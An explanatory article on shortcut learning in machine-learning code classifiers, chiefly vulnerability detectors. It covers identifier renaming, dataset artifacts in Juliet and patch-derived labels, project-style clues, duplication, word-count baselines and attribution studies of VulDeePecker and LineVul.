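# Shortcut learning in models of code: identifier names, formatting and other misleading cues

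## What is a shortcut in a model that classifies code?

A code classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to a piece of source code. A vulnerability detector labels a function as vulnerable or safe, while other classifiers name a program's likely author or estimate whether a person or a machine wrote it. Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier gets its labels right for a reason that has little to do with the task, for example because the vulnerable functions in its training data happen to share certain variable names. The classifier can then score well in testing but do badly on new code.

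FFmpeg, an open-source library for audio and video, contains a short function called `av_fft_init`. It allocates a block of memory, tries to initialise it, frees it if that fails, and returns it. In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) gave a vulnerability detector a version of this function that they describe as leaking memory. The detector, built on CodeBERT, a 2020 language model for code, put the probability of a vulnerability at 0.95. They then renamed three variables: `s` became `out1`, `nbits` became `dst0` and `inverse` became `out0`. The probability fell to 0.23, although the program would behave the same and still leak memory.

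A C programmer may have trouble seeing the leak in such a short function, but the example does not depend on the leak being real. Two programs that behave identically are either both vulnerable or both safe, so a detector that labels them differently is wrong about one of them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the changed prediction to the training data, where the old names were associated with the label "vulnerable" and the new ones with "safe". They chose the new names for that association, so the example does not show how often such renaming would change predictions across a whole test set.

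### From source text to verdict

Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) set up the task in *Devign* in a form that is still standard. Each training example pairs a function with a label, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. The model outputs a probability, a loss function penalises the gap between that probability and the label, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the output and the label, a model that gives the right answer because the function never frees its memory incurs the same loss as one that gives the same answer because of a variable name.

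Software first cuts the source text into tokens: keywords, operators, brackets, numbers and identifiers, which are the names that programmers choose for variables, functions and types. Tokenisers for language models usually also break rare words into pieces, so `av_fft_init` may become `av`, `fft` and `init`, with underscores between them. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) describes two common schemes, WordPiece and byte-level encoding, which both start from single characters and merge frequent combinations. Each piece then becomes a vector of numbers. Identifiers enter the model in the same form as keywords such as `if` and `return`, and nothing in the input marks them as arbitrary.

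*CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) treats code as a plain sequence of such tokens. Its model is a transformer with 125 million parameters, a network that repeatedly updates each token's vector using the others. It was first trained on GitHub code in six languages, not including C, to fill in hidden tokens and to spot tokens that had been replaced with plausible substitutes. Names help with both tasks, so this pre-training already rewards using them. For classification, a special marker is placed in front of the sequence, and its final vector summarizes the whole sequence. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples, until the summary vector yields usable classifications.

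Devign belongs to a different family, the graph-based models. Its nodes come from the function's syntax tree, the nested structure of blocks, statements and expressions that a parser builds. Four kinds of edge join them:

- syntax edges, between a parent and its children in the tree;
- control-flow edges, from a statement to whatever may run next;
- data-flow edges, from one use of a variable to a later one;
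- sequence edges, between neighbouring tokens in the text.

Over several rounds, each node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours, and the last layers turn all the node vectors into one probability. Renaming identifiers can change that probability even though it leaves every edge in place, because each node's starting vector encodes both the node's type and its source text, which includes the names.

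### What a test score can and cannot reveal

To check that a model has learned more than its training examples, researchers usually split one pool of labelled functions at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test functions are new to the model, but they share the patterns of the training functions. If most functions with a variable called `nbits` are labelled "vulnerable" in the training part, most of those in the test part are too.

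*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups this problem with several related ones under the name "shortcut learning". The paper sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out examples from the same pool, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on data from a different distribution, where the intended rule would still work. The paper's toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would have fitted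 the training pictures just as well, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. This has a close counterpart in code, where the software project corresponds to the hospital.

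Scoring the test is also difficult because vulnerable functions are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and a detector flags 150 functions, 60 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of vulnerable functions it catches, is 60/100, or 60%. Its precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, is 60/150, or 40%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.48. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of safe functions that the detector correctly passes. The detector passes 810 of the 900 safe functions, or 90%, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. The table compares this detector with two that ignore the code.

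| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 150 alarms, 60 right | 87% | 60% | 40% | 0.48 | 75% |
| Flags nothing | 90% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 50% |
| Flags everything | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 50% |

Rahman and colleagues use F1 because, on their unbalanced data, a detector that flags nothing would have the highest accuracy. But F1 depends on the proportion of flawed functions in the test set. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) pairs every flawed function with its repaired version, so a detector that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision. Its F1 of 0.67 looks respectable even though it ignores its input, while its balanced accuracy stays at 50%.

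No choice of metric exposes a shortcut, though, as long as the test data share the training data's patterns. Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, describe a detector with an F1 of 97 out of 100 that correctly called a flawed program buggy. An automatic procedure then cut the program down piece by piece, for as long as the detector still called it buggy. The detector gave the same verdict on the final version, even though it no longer contained the bug.

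More recent models can also perform worse on some kinds of data than their overall score suggests. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a seven-billion-parameter detector that writes out its reasoning before it answers with a version that learned to answer directly. The direct version had the better F1 on the full Python test data, 0.80 against 0.72, but its F1 fell to 0.50 on kinds of weakness absent from training, while the reasoning version's stayed at 0.72. The drop does not prove that the direct version used a shortcut, since it may have lacked knowledge of the unfamiliar weaknesses.

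### Exact terms, and a test that code makes possible

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold where people use the model. An artifact is a feature that correlates with the label because of how the dataset was made, not because of what the label means. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so it succeeds on the test set but fails where the correlation doesn't hold. Spurious correlations can also arise without an artifact. For example, cows usually do stand on grass, but an image classifier that relies on grass to identify them will miss a cow on a beach.

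Code allows an unusually clear test for shortcuts, because a program can be rewritten without changing its behaviour. Such a rewriting is called a semantics-preserving transformation. Examples are reformatting a C file and consistent renaming, which replaces an identifier everywhere it refers to the same thing. Renaming can break programs that look names up while running, so Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases from their renaming test, Face/Off. Let t be a semantics-preserving transformation, x a program and f the classifier. If the label depends only on behaviour, x and t(x) must share a label, so whenever f(x) differs from f(t(x)), the classifier is wrong on at least one of them. This generalises the argument about `av_fft_init`. However, a classifier whose output doesn't change under renaming may still depend on some other surface feature.

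### Why names usually carry information

A classifier may have good reason to use names, even though they make no difference to what a program does, because programmers choose them for a reason. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) describes source code as having two audiences, the computer that executes it and the people who need to understand it. Any variable name will do for the computer, but names help people understand the program. The survey cites a figure that identifiers account for almost 70% of the characters in source code.

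The idea that this human side of code is open to statistics goes back to Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*. Their conjecture, now known as the naturalness hypothesis, is that the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, so that statistical language models can predict them much as they predict English. To test it they built n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens before it, and measured cross-entropy, the model's average surprise per token in bits:

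H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the document's tokens and p is the probability that the model gave each one. For English, the figure levelled off a little under 8 bits, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 250 equally likely words. For code, it fell below 2 bits in some cases, which is like choosing among fewer than four. Hindle and colleagues had removed the comments first, so the regularity was in the code itself.

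Java's rigid grammar cannot fully explain why Java code is predictable. Researchers trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's, even though all ten share the same grammar. Each project has its own vocabulary and habits, which helps with code completion. A classifier can also use these differences to recognise the project, if doing so helps it predict the label.

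Sometimes a model's only evidence of what a call does is the name of the function being called. `av_fft_init` calls `av_malloc` and `av_freep`, but a detector that receives one function at a time doesn't receive their bodies. Rahman and colleagues count these two names as causal features, meaning features that a correct verdict should rest on, because they refer to functions defined elsewhere. `nbits`, in contrast, is a parameter of `av_fft_init`, which would work identically if the parameter had any other name. Shen and colleagues make the same distinction in their standard test, which renames only identifiers that the snippet defines.

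### Useful, unnecessary, misleading

The same cue can be useful on average, unnecessary for the answer, and misleading in a particular program. For example, the variable name `sorted_items` is useful because, across a large body of code, most variables with that name hold sorted lists. It is unnecessary because anyone who can see the whole program can check whether the list is sorted without relying on the name. It is misleading in a program where somebody has deleted the call that sorts the list.

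Shen and colleagues write that dependence on names is "not a binary attribute". They give models the same program first with informative names, then with placeholders such as `var0`, then with names taken from unrelated code, and measure how the answers change. Renaming had less effect in a control task where the code near a variable was enough to determine its type. The models in their experiments date from 2024 or earlier. People depend on names too. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which programmers found defects faster with descriptive names and formed a false first impression from misleading cues.

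What counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", which matters for code because a feature that is noise for one label can be evidence for another.

Relying on a variable name such as `password` does not seem to be a shortcut when a classifier looks for hard-coded credentials, which are secrets that a programmer has left in the source. The link between name and content holds in the field as well as in the dataset, because programmers tend to call passwords passwords. One of Biringa and Kul's examples is a `token_secret` with the value `cjdmmh3`, a string that could be anything without the name. Their definition of a password credential explicitly includes a keyword in the variable name. Engineers who write detection rules by hand use the same cue. GitHub's *CodeQL library for Python*, part of a rule-based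 code analyser, has patterns for names that suggest a password and others for names that suggest the value is safely hashed or encrypted. A classifier that relies on names can still make mistakes. If it stops reporting a secret when the variable is renamed `x2`, the renaming test would suggest a shortcut, but the classifier has a blind spot for badly named secrets. It may also raise a false alarm over a `password_prompt` that holds only the words "Enter your password". The name `password` would be irrelevant to a detector of memory leaks.

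A function called `bad` is a much easier case. The US National Security Agency created the Juliet test suite to assess static analysis tools, which look for flaws in code without running it. By the rules in NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), the main flawed function in a C++ test case is named `bad` and its sound counterpart `good`; in C the names end in `_bad` and `_good`. The convention makes it easy to tell correct reports from false alarms, and it doesn't affect tools that ignore names. But it reveals the label to a model that learns from examples. A one-line pattern match could sort the functions perfectly, yet it would be worthless on real software, where developers don't label their mistakes, so the cue is purely an artifact. Zhou and colleagues objected to it in 2019, and Nie and colleagues were still removing it in 2025. They deleted the comments, gave random names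 to any function with "good" or "bad" in its name, and removed the same words from variables and print statements.

The choice between tabs and spaces falls somewhere between the two. It has no effect on behaviour in C, though Python is the standard exception, as Allamanis and colleagues point out, because indentation there marks where a block begins and ends. The Linux kernel's style rules call for tabs and those of QEMU, a machine emulator, call for spaces. Both projects are in Devign's data, where 11,198 of 16,583 kernel functions are labelled "vulnerable", against 6,648 of QEMU's 15,645. If every file followed its project's style, the rule "tabs mean vulnerable" would have a balanced accuracy of 63% on these two projects without using any information about security. A model can exploit this only if its tokeniser keeps white space. The rule would fail on any tab-indented project with few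 flaws, so it is a shortcut for a vulnerability detector. But indentation is fair evidence for a classifier that identifies a file's author, at least until somebody runs an automatic formatter over the code.

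## Why do code datasets reward shortcuts?

Source code is easy to collect, but finding out which functions contain a security flaw takes expert time. Four professional researchers spent 600 hours labelling the data for Devign, according to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026). Most dataset builders save labour by taking labels from records of past security patches or from test programs written with known flaws, but both methods let artifacts into the data.

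### Labels from security patches

Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, describe the usual recipe. It starts from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities:

1. Follow the links in each CVE entry to the commit that fixed the flaw. A commit is a recorded change to a project's code.
2. Compare the changed files before and after the commit, and pick out the functions that differ.
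3. Label the old version of each of these functions "vulnerable" and the new version "safe".
4. To get more safe examples, add functions from the same files that the commit left alone.

The recipe treats every function that the commit changed as flawed, but developers often make unrelated changes in the same commit. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 136 changes that came from supposed security fixes but had nothing to do with a vulnerability. About 41% of them changed tests, and 38% were ordinary bug fixes or new features. Some of the commits weren't security fixes. Some builders search commit messages for suspicious words instead of using the CVE list, and one such search picked up a change to a computer game because its message contained "attack".

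Many of the wrong labels follow patterns that a model can learn, whereas randomly scattered errors would mainly make training harder. *Mono* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a commit that gave the dataset MegaVul 15 labelled functions, 14 of them wrongly labelled. Only one change fixed the flaw, while the others replaced a standard `assert` with the project's own `CV_Assert`. A model trained on these functions could learn that `assert` means "vulnerable" and `CV_Assert` means "safe". Similarly, if dataset builders don't filter out changes to tests, a model could learn to treat the word `test` in a function name as a sign of vulnerability.

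### Labels built into test programs

Test programs avoid this problem because their writers know where they put the flaws. The best-known collection is the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It includes the Juliet suite, which uses the function names `good` and `bad`.

Germano, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Biased Synthetic Data Effects on Large Language Model-Based Software Vulnerability Detection*, worked with 64,099 flawed Juliet programs and their repaired counterparts. In the original files, comments that begin with "FLAW" or "FIX" explain what is wrong or how the code avoids it. Earlier studies had removed the comments and replaced the telling names, but two other clues had gone unnoticed:

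- Functions declared `static void` appear in 99.7% of the safe files and only 8.3% of the vulnerable ones.
- A "cascade", a short function that just calls other functions one after another, appears in 99.6% of the safe files and 0.01% of the vulnerable ones.

Both clues come from how Juliet organises its test cases. The repaired code sits in helper functions, and a function named `good` calls them. A rule that passes every file with a `static void` function and flags the rest would have a balanced accuracy of about 96%. The same rule based on cascades would reach 99.8%.

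To test whether a model would use the two structural clues, Germano and colleagues removed the comments and telling names from the data, then made one version with the clues and one without. CodeBERT, trained on the version with the clues, was 99.6% accurate on held-out files from that version but only 63.0% accurate on the version without them. There it still caught 99.6% of the vulnerable samples, but only 54.7% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. It had learned to recognise safe files by the clues, so it flagged most safe samples once the clues were gone.

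A second CodeBERT model, trained on the cleaned data, scored 98.5% on it. Germano and colleagues conclude that it had learned to detect the vulnerabilities, but their own example of a cleaned pair suggests it may have learned a shortcut instead. Both programs create a 50-character buffer called `VAR0` and a 100-character buffer called `VAR1`. The vulnerable program copies a long string into `VAR0`, while the repaired one copies it into `VAR1`. A model could compare the buffer sizes with the length of the string, or it could learn that `data = VAR0` means "vulnerable". The original code called the two buffers `dataBadBuffer` and `dataGoodBuffer`, in that order, so the neutral names preserve the old clue in this example.

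### Clues to the project

Shortcuts can arise even in real code with perfect labels. Suppose a dataset combines two projects. Project A has 80 vulnerable functions in 100 and uses snake_case names, such as `read_buffer`. Project B has 20 vulnerable functions in 100 and uses camelCase names, such as `readBuffer`. A model learns the rule "snake_case means vulnerable".

| Data | Vulnerable | Safe | Correct answers | Accuracy |
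|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, snake_case | 80 | 20 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Project B, camelCase | 20 | 80 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| A and B together | 100 | 100 | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Project C, snake_case | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 | 50% |

The rule flags every function in project A and none in project B, so it doesn't distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones within either project. Its 80% comes entirely from distinguishing the two projects. On project C, which is new and balanced, it does no better than guessing, and would do no better if project C used camelCase. A random split of the pooled data would hide the problem, because the test set would also contain functions from both projects. Any other feature that differs between the projects, such as indentation or the name of an in-house memory function, would work as well as the naming style.

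The kernel and QEMU functions in Devign are a milder case of the same imbalance. More recent collections lean heavily towards the Linux kernel, whose developers began assigning their own CVE numbers in February 2024 and now issue thousands a year. In Ouchebara and Dupont's dataset, VulSpot, the kernel accounts for 75.1% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions. Taking safe functions from the same files helps, because they share the kernel's style, but the proportion of vulnerable functions can still differ between projects.

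A vulnerability detector can score much lower on unfamiliar projects. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) describes a simple detector that uses weighted word counts and basic measurements of the code. It scored 0.642 on a random split and about 0.43 to 0.44 on unfamiliar projects. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The loss of project-specific clues may explain part of the drop, but new projects also contain unfamiliar kinds of code and flaws.

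*VulStyle* (2026) deliberately gives its detector measurements of coding style along with the code. The detector outperformed other models on several common datasets, but the style signal breaks down in projects that use an automatic formatter and in machine-generated code.

Copied code also lets a model remember a label instead of working it out. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that an audit by Croft and colleagues found duplication rates between 17% and 99% in vulnerability datasets. Ouchebara and Dupont count two functions as near-duplicates if they share at least 80% of their five-token sequences. When they split their C and C++ data at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training data. Usually this was the function's own repaired version, which has the opposite label, so a model that copied the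 label would be wrong. When they kept all functions from the same commit on the same side of the split, 16% still had a near-duplicate, and these remaining copies are more likely to help a model that memorises.

Nong and colleagues found that 49 of the 90 datasets for which such leakage matters have no measures to address it. Testing on a second dataset may not help, because datasets can overlap. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) found that 69.8% of the vulnerabilities in PrimeVul, a popular dataset, also appear in DiverseVul.

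### What a function's own code leaves open

Such clues help a model even more when its input doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) investigated how often this happens. They first surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading software engineering and security venues from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of the papers, the task was to decide whether a function contained a flaw from that function alone. The BigVul, Devign or ReVeal datasets were used in 53 of the papers.

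Two security researchers then checked 300 functions labelled "vulnerable", 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They read the patch and any CVE report, judged each function independently and discussed their disagreements. The work took more than 150 hours. The table shows how many labels were right and why the others were wrong.

| Dataset | Truly vulnerable | Error in identifying the patch | Knock-on change | Unrelated change | Undecided |
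|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 39 | 13 | 29 | 19 | 0 |
| Devign | 47 | 27 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| DiverseVul | 65 | 1 | 23 | 11 | 0 |

Knock-on changes account for almost half of the errors. To fix a buffer overflow, for example, a developer may have to add a parameter for the buffer's size to a function. Every function that calls it must then change, and the recipe labels them all "vulnerable". Devign found its patches by searching commit messages for security-related words, which helps explain why its errors more often came from identifying the wrong commits.

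That left 151 functions that really were vulnerable. The researchers could not establish the flaw in any of them from the function alone. For example, one function from a machine-learning library divides by `num_splits`, so the program crashes if that number is zero. But every caller might already rule out zero, and then there would be no vulnerability. Depending on the dataset, 43% to 52% of the flaws depended on what another function does, and 40% to 47% on the arguments that the function receives.

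Risse and colleagues also took 90 functions labelled "safe" and tried to invent, for each one, a reasonable program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. One of these functions copies web request data and would crash if a caller passed it a null pointer.

These results show that a function's own code is rarely enough to determine its label, but it can still be informative. A function that divides without checking for zero is riskier than one that checks, and a model can reasonably give it a higher probability of being vulnerable. The 82 invented programs also don't show that the "safe" labels were wrong, since a label describes the function in its actual program. But the model is trained to predict a definite label for every function, so when the code isn't enough to determine the label, the model can reduce its errors further by using anything else that correlates with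 it.

Supplying more code doesn't always solve this. Gao and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the CVEs in MegaVul have patches whose purpose remains unclear even to a human or automated analyst who can search the rest of the project's code. One such patch added a few lines to catch an error that could otherwise make a device restart endlessly. The original code looked valid. A model trained on this example might learn to treat ordinary code without error handling as vulnerable.

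### What word counts can achieve

A reduced-input baseline is a simple model that receives only part of the input. If it still predicts the label well, the missing part wasn't needed for that score. Risse and colleagues gave their baseline only each function's word counts, not the word order. The sequences `free(p); use(p);` and `use(p); free(p);` have identical word counts, though only the first uses memory after releasing it.

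They trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 with the best published results they found. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every function as vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

| Dataset | Best published model | Word counts | Flag everything |
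|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, a model with no information about the order of operations comes within 0.10 of the best detector. The Devign scores are harder to interpret, because nearly half of its functions are labelled "vulnerable" and flagging every function scores higher than using word counts. Accuracy is more useful there. Word counts reach 63%, compared with 68% for the best published model and 52% for a detector that labels every function "safe". On DiverseVul, word counts are hardly better than flagging everything.

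The experiment proves that a model can score well on BigVul, and to a lesser degree on Devign, without analysing what the code does. It does not prove that any particular detector does so, since two models can reach similar scores by different rules. Risse and colleagues concede this when they present the result, although they later call spurious correlations the "only plausible explanation" for the detectors' good performance. Some words are also reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, such as a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. The low score on DiverseVul doesn't rule out shortcuts that depend on layout or word order.

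Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, applied the same idea to PrimeVul. Its builders had combined older datasets, removed duplicates, tightened the labels and put later commits in the test set. The baseline used 23 measurements of each function, such as the number of loops, local variables and pointer operations. Its F1 was 0.203, against 0.207 for the best language model, UniXcoder, and 0.044 for random guessing. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than 90% of the baseline's score. Even with cleaner data, then, the language models had no clear advantage over simple counts, although every score was low. The counts may also reflect a real risk, since a longer function has more places for mistakes.

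Weissberg and colleagues then tested whether the language models depended on these measurements. They took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history and compared the change in a model's prediction with the changes in the 23 measurements. The measurements explained 42% of the variation for UniXcoder and 25% for another small model, LineVul. They explained almost nothing for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have about seven billion parameters each. CodeGen 2.5 still had an F1 of 0.186, not far below the baseline's, so a score close to the baseline's does not show that a model follows the baseline's rule. The 42% is only a rough measure of dependence, because real revisions change many things besides these measurements. All the models date from before 2025.

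### Datasets built to avoid these faults

Labels can be made more accurate. For *CleanVul*, Li, Zhang and colleagues filtered out changes to tests and had a language model rate how likely each remaining change was to fix a vulnerability. In a sample they checked by hand, this raised the share of true vulnerability fixes from 28.7% to 90.6%. But a model trained on correct labels may still fail to generalize. About 94% of the labels in SVEN, a small hand-checked dataset, are correct. In the *CleanVul* experiments, the language model GraphCodeBERT trained on SVEN was 81.9% accurate on held-out SVEN functions but only 52.5% accurate on PrimeVul, where guessing gives 50%. SVEN covers few kinds of weakness, so the model may have failed because it hadn't learned about the others rather than because it relied on a shortcut.

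Li, Bui and colleagues built a training set, TitanVul, and a separate test set, BenchVul, which covers 25 dangerous types of weakness. When UniXcoder was trained on BigVul, its accuracy was 77.6% on BigVul's own test functions but 51.9% on BenchVul. When it was trained on TitanVul, its accuracy was 58.4% on TitanVul's test functions and 76.7% on BenchVul. However, BenchVul may have an artifact of its own. Language models wrote 82% of it, according to Ouchebara and Dupont. The generating system adds comments to its repaired code that explain the original flaw and the fix, while its comments on flawed code don't mention the flaw. Unless these comments are removed, they could reveal the label, as Juliet's do. Adding generated examples to the training data raised the score on BenchVul to 87.4%. The extra examples may have taught the model about rare weaknesses or made it familiar with patterns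 in the generated code.

Another remedy is to pair every vulnerable function with its patched version and leave out unrelated safe code. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) describes a dataset of 12,190 such pairs, designed to stop models from relying on clues about which project a function comes from. In the example above, project A would contribute 80 vulnerable functions and 80 patched ones, all in snake_case, so the naming rule would be right only 50% of the time. Pairing alone doesn't supply missing context, so *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) adds it to 2,000 pairs. The context averages 13,249 tokens, compared with 1,574 for the functions. A model handles a pair correctly only if it flags the vulnerable version and doesn't flag the patched one, which random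 guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

VulSpot, released in November 2026, combines several of these remedies. It rates the reliability of each "vulnerable" label and offers pairs, a test set without Linux code and a split that reserves whole projects for testing. Its recommended splits keep near-duplicates of training functions out of the test data. Users still have to choose the right version, because the patch never touched 93% of the safe functions in the full C and C++ dataset, and those functions may differ from the vulnerable ones in many irrelevant ways. The context it provides covers called functions, types, macros and global variables, but not callers, so it would not settle many of the cases in which Risse and colleagues found that the flaw depended on a function's arguments. Ouchebara and Dupont have not yet checked their reliability ratings by hand.

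Nong and colleagues see no general improvement in datasets of labelled code. Of those they assessed, 3 of the 8 published up to 2023 had independently checked labels, compared with 2 of the 7 published in 2026. Among datasets with runnable tests or attacks, 23 of 24 did. An input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw is there, and a model that has to produce such an input cannot succeed just by recognising the project. But 78.9% of CVEs have no public demonstration of this kind, and some problems, such as weak encryption, don't show up in a test run. None of the 24 runnable datasets served as training data.

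## What do explanation methods reveal about the cues a classifier uses?

A word-count baseline can show that a shortcut would work on a dataset, but not that a particular detector uses it. Attribution methods examine the detector itself by scoring how much each token in an input contributed to the prediction. If a detector flags a function and the highest scores fall on a comment, the detector may have used the comment as a shortcut.

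### From a prediction to a score for each line

One common method, integrated gradients, compares the real input with an empty one, such as a row of filler tokens. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, give the formula:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the empty one and f is the model's output. As α rises from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from empty to real. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the number xᵢ at each point along the way, and the integral averages these sensitivities. Since each token is a vector of numbers, its score is the sum of the scores for those numbers.

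The method needs the whole path because the gradient at the endpoint alone can miss a token's effect. Suppose a detector's output is min(1, 2x), where x runs from 0 (token absent) to 1 (token present). At x = 1 the output has reached its ceiling, so the gradient is 0 and the token seems not to matter. Along the path, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1, which matches the rise in the output from 0 to 1.

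Layer-wise relevance propagation instead works backwards from the output. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. If an output of 0.9 came from two neurons that contributed 2 units and 1 unit, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. It repeats this layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input tokens. With either method, a negative score means the token counted against the prediction.

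Researchers usually add up the token scores in each line and compare the highest-scoring lines with the lines known to be faulty. Pintore and colleagues turn this into a single number, detection alignment. They rescale the line scores to run from 0 to 1 and give each line a second value g, which is 1 for a faulty line and 0 for any other. With r as a line's rescaled score, the alignment is

DA = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

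Suppose a four-line function has scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the second line is faulty. The minimums add up to 0.5 and the maximums to 2.5, so the alignment is 0.2. It would be 1 if the faulty line had all the relevance.

### Buffer sizes and brackets in VulDeePecker

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues applied relevance propagation to VulDeePecker, a 2018 neural network that classifies short code snippets. Its data contained 39,757 snippets that involve buffers, 26% of them labelled "vulnerable". While reading a sample, they noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class, so they counted how often those sizes occurred.

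| Buffer size | Occurrences | Share in safe snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

Since 74% of all snippets are safe, the figure for size 3 is close to chance. Sizes 32 and 1,024 are strong clues to the label, but together they occur only 216 times.

VulDeePecker's network cannot distinguish a buffer of size 32 from one of size 100. Before the network receives a snippet, the software replaces numbers with generic tokens such as `INT1` and cuts the snippet to 50 tokens.

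Arp and colleagues then took the ten highest-scoring tokens in each training snippet and counted how often each one appeared. `INT1` was among the ten in 70.8% of snippets, an opening bracket in 61.1%, a closing square bracket in 32.1% and a comma in 26.0%. They conclude that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts, but these tokens are common in all C code. If a 50-token snippet contains five opening brackets, ten tokens picked at random would include at least one of them 69% of the time. Unless the counts are compared with a random baseline like this, they are weak evidence of what the network had learned.

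A simpler model provides firmer evidence about the dataset. Arp and colleagues trained a linear classifier on short token sequences, and the version that used three tokens at a time worked best. With both models set to raise false alarms on 2.9% of safe snippets, this version detected 96.3% of the vulnerable ones, while VulDeePecker, which has 18 times as many parameters, detected 81.8%. So a model can do very well on these data without representing how one part of a snippet affects another.

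The preprocessing gives the best reason to suspect a shortcut. To decide whether a copy overflows a buffer, a reader has to compare the buffer's size with the content's length. In one example from the dataset, preprocessing replaced the buffer's size with a generic token, and the snippet doesn't include the value of the string being copied. A detector that classifies such snippets correctly must be using some other feature or guessing correctly by chance.

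### Comment lines in LineVul

LineVul, released in 2022, is a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities. In *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (2025) tested it on BigVul, which records the lines that each security patch changed. LineVul flagged 937 of 1,055 vulnerable functions. The researchers computed integrated gradients for all 937 and counted a line as contributing if its token scores added up to more than zero.

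At least one comment line contributed to the prediction in 39% of the flagged functions. Comments don't affect what a program does, so this is a plausible sign of a shortcut. But the measure doesn't show how much the comments mattered. It counts even a comment with a tiny positive score, and a function with more comments is more likely to contain one. Al Debeyan and colleagues later write that LineVul "based its decisions on comment lines" in these functions, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports.

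They also checked whether the vulnerable lines contributed to the predictions, but the paper gives two different results. According to the abstract, 43% of the correct predictions were not based on the vulnerable lines. The body gives the figure as 38%, because only 62% of the vulnerable lines had positive scores. But the 62% is a share of lines, so it doesn't show that 38% of the predictions ignored the flaw. It is also not much better than chance, since about half the lines would have positive scores if the signs were random.

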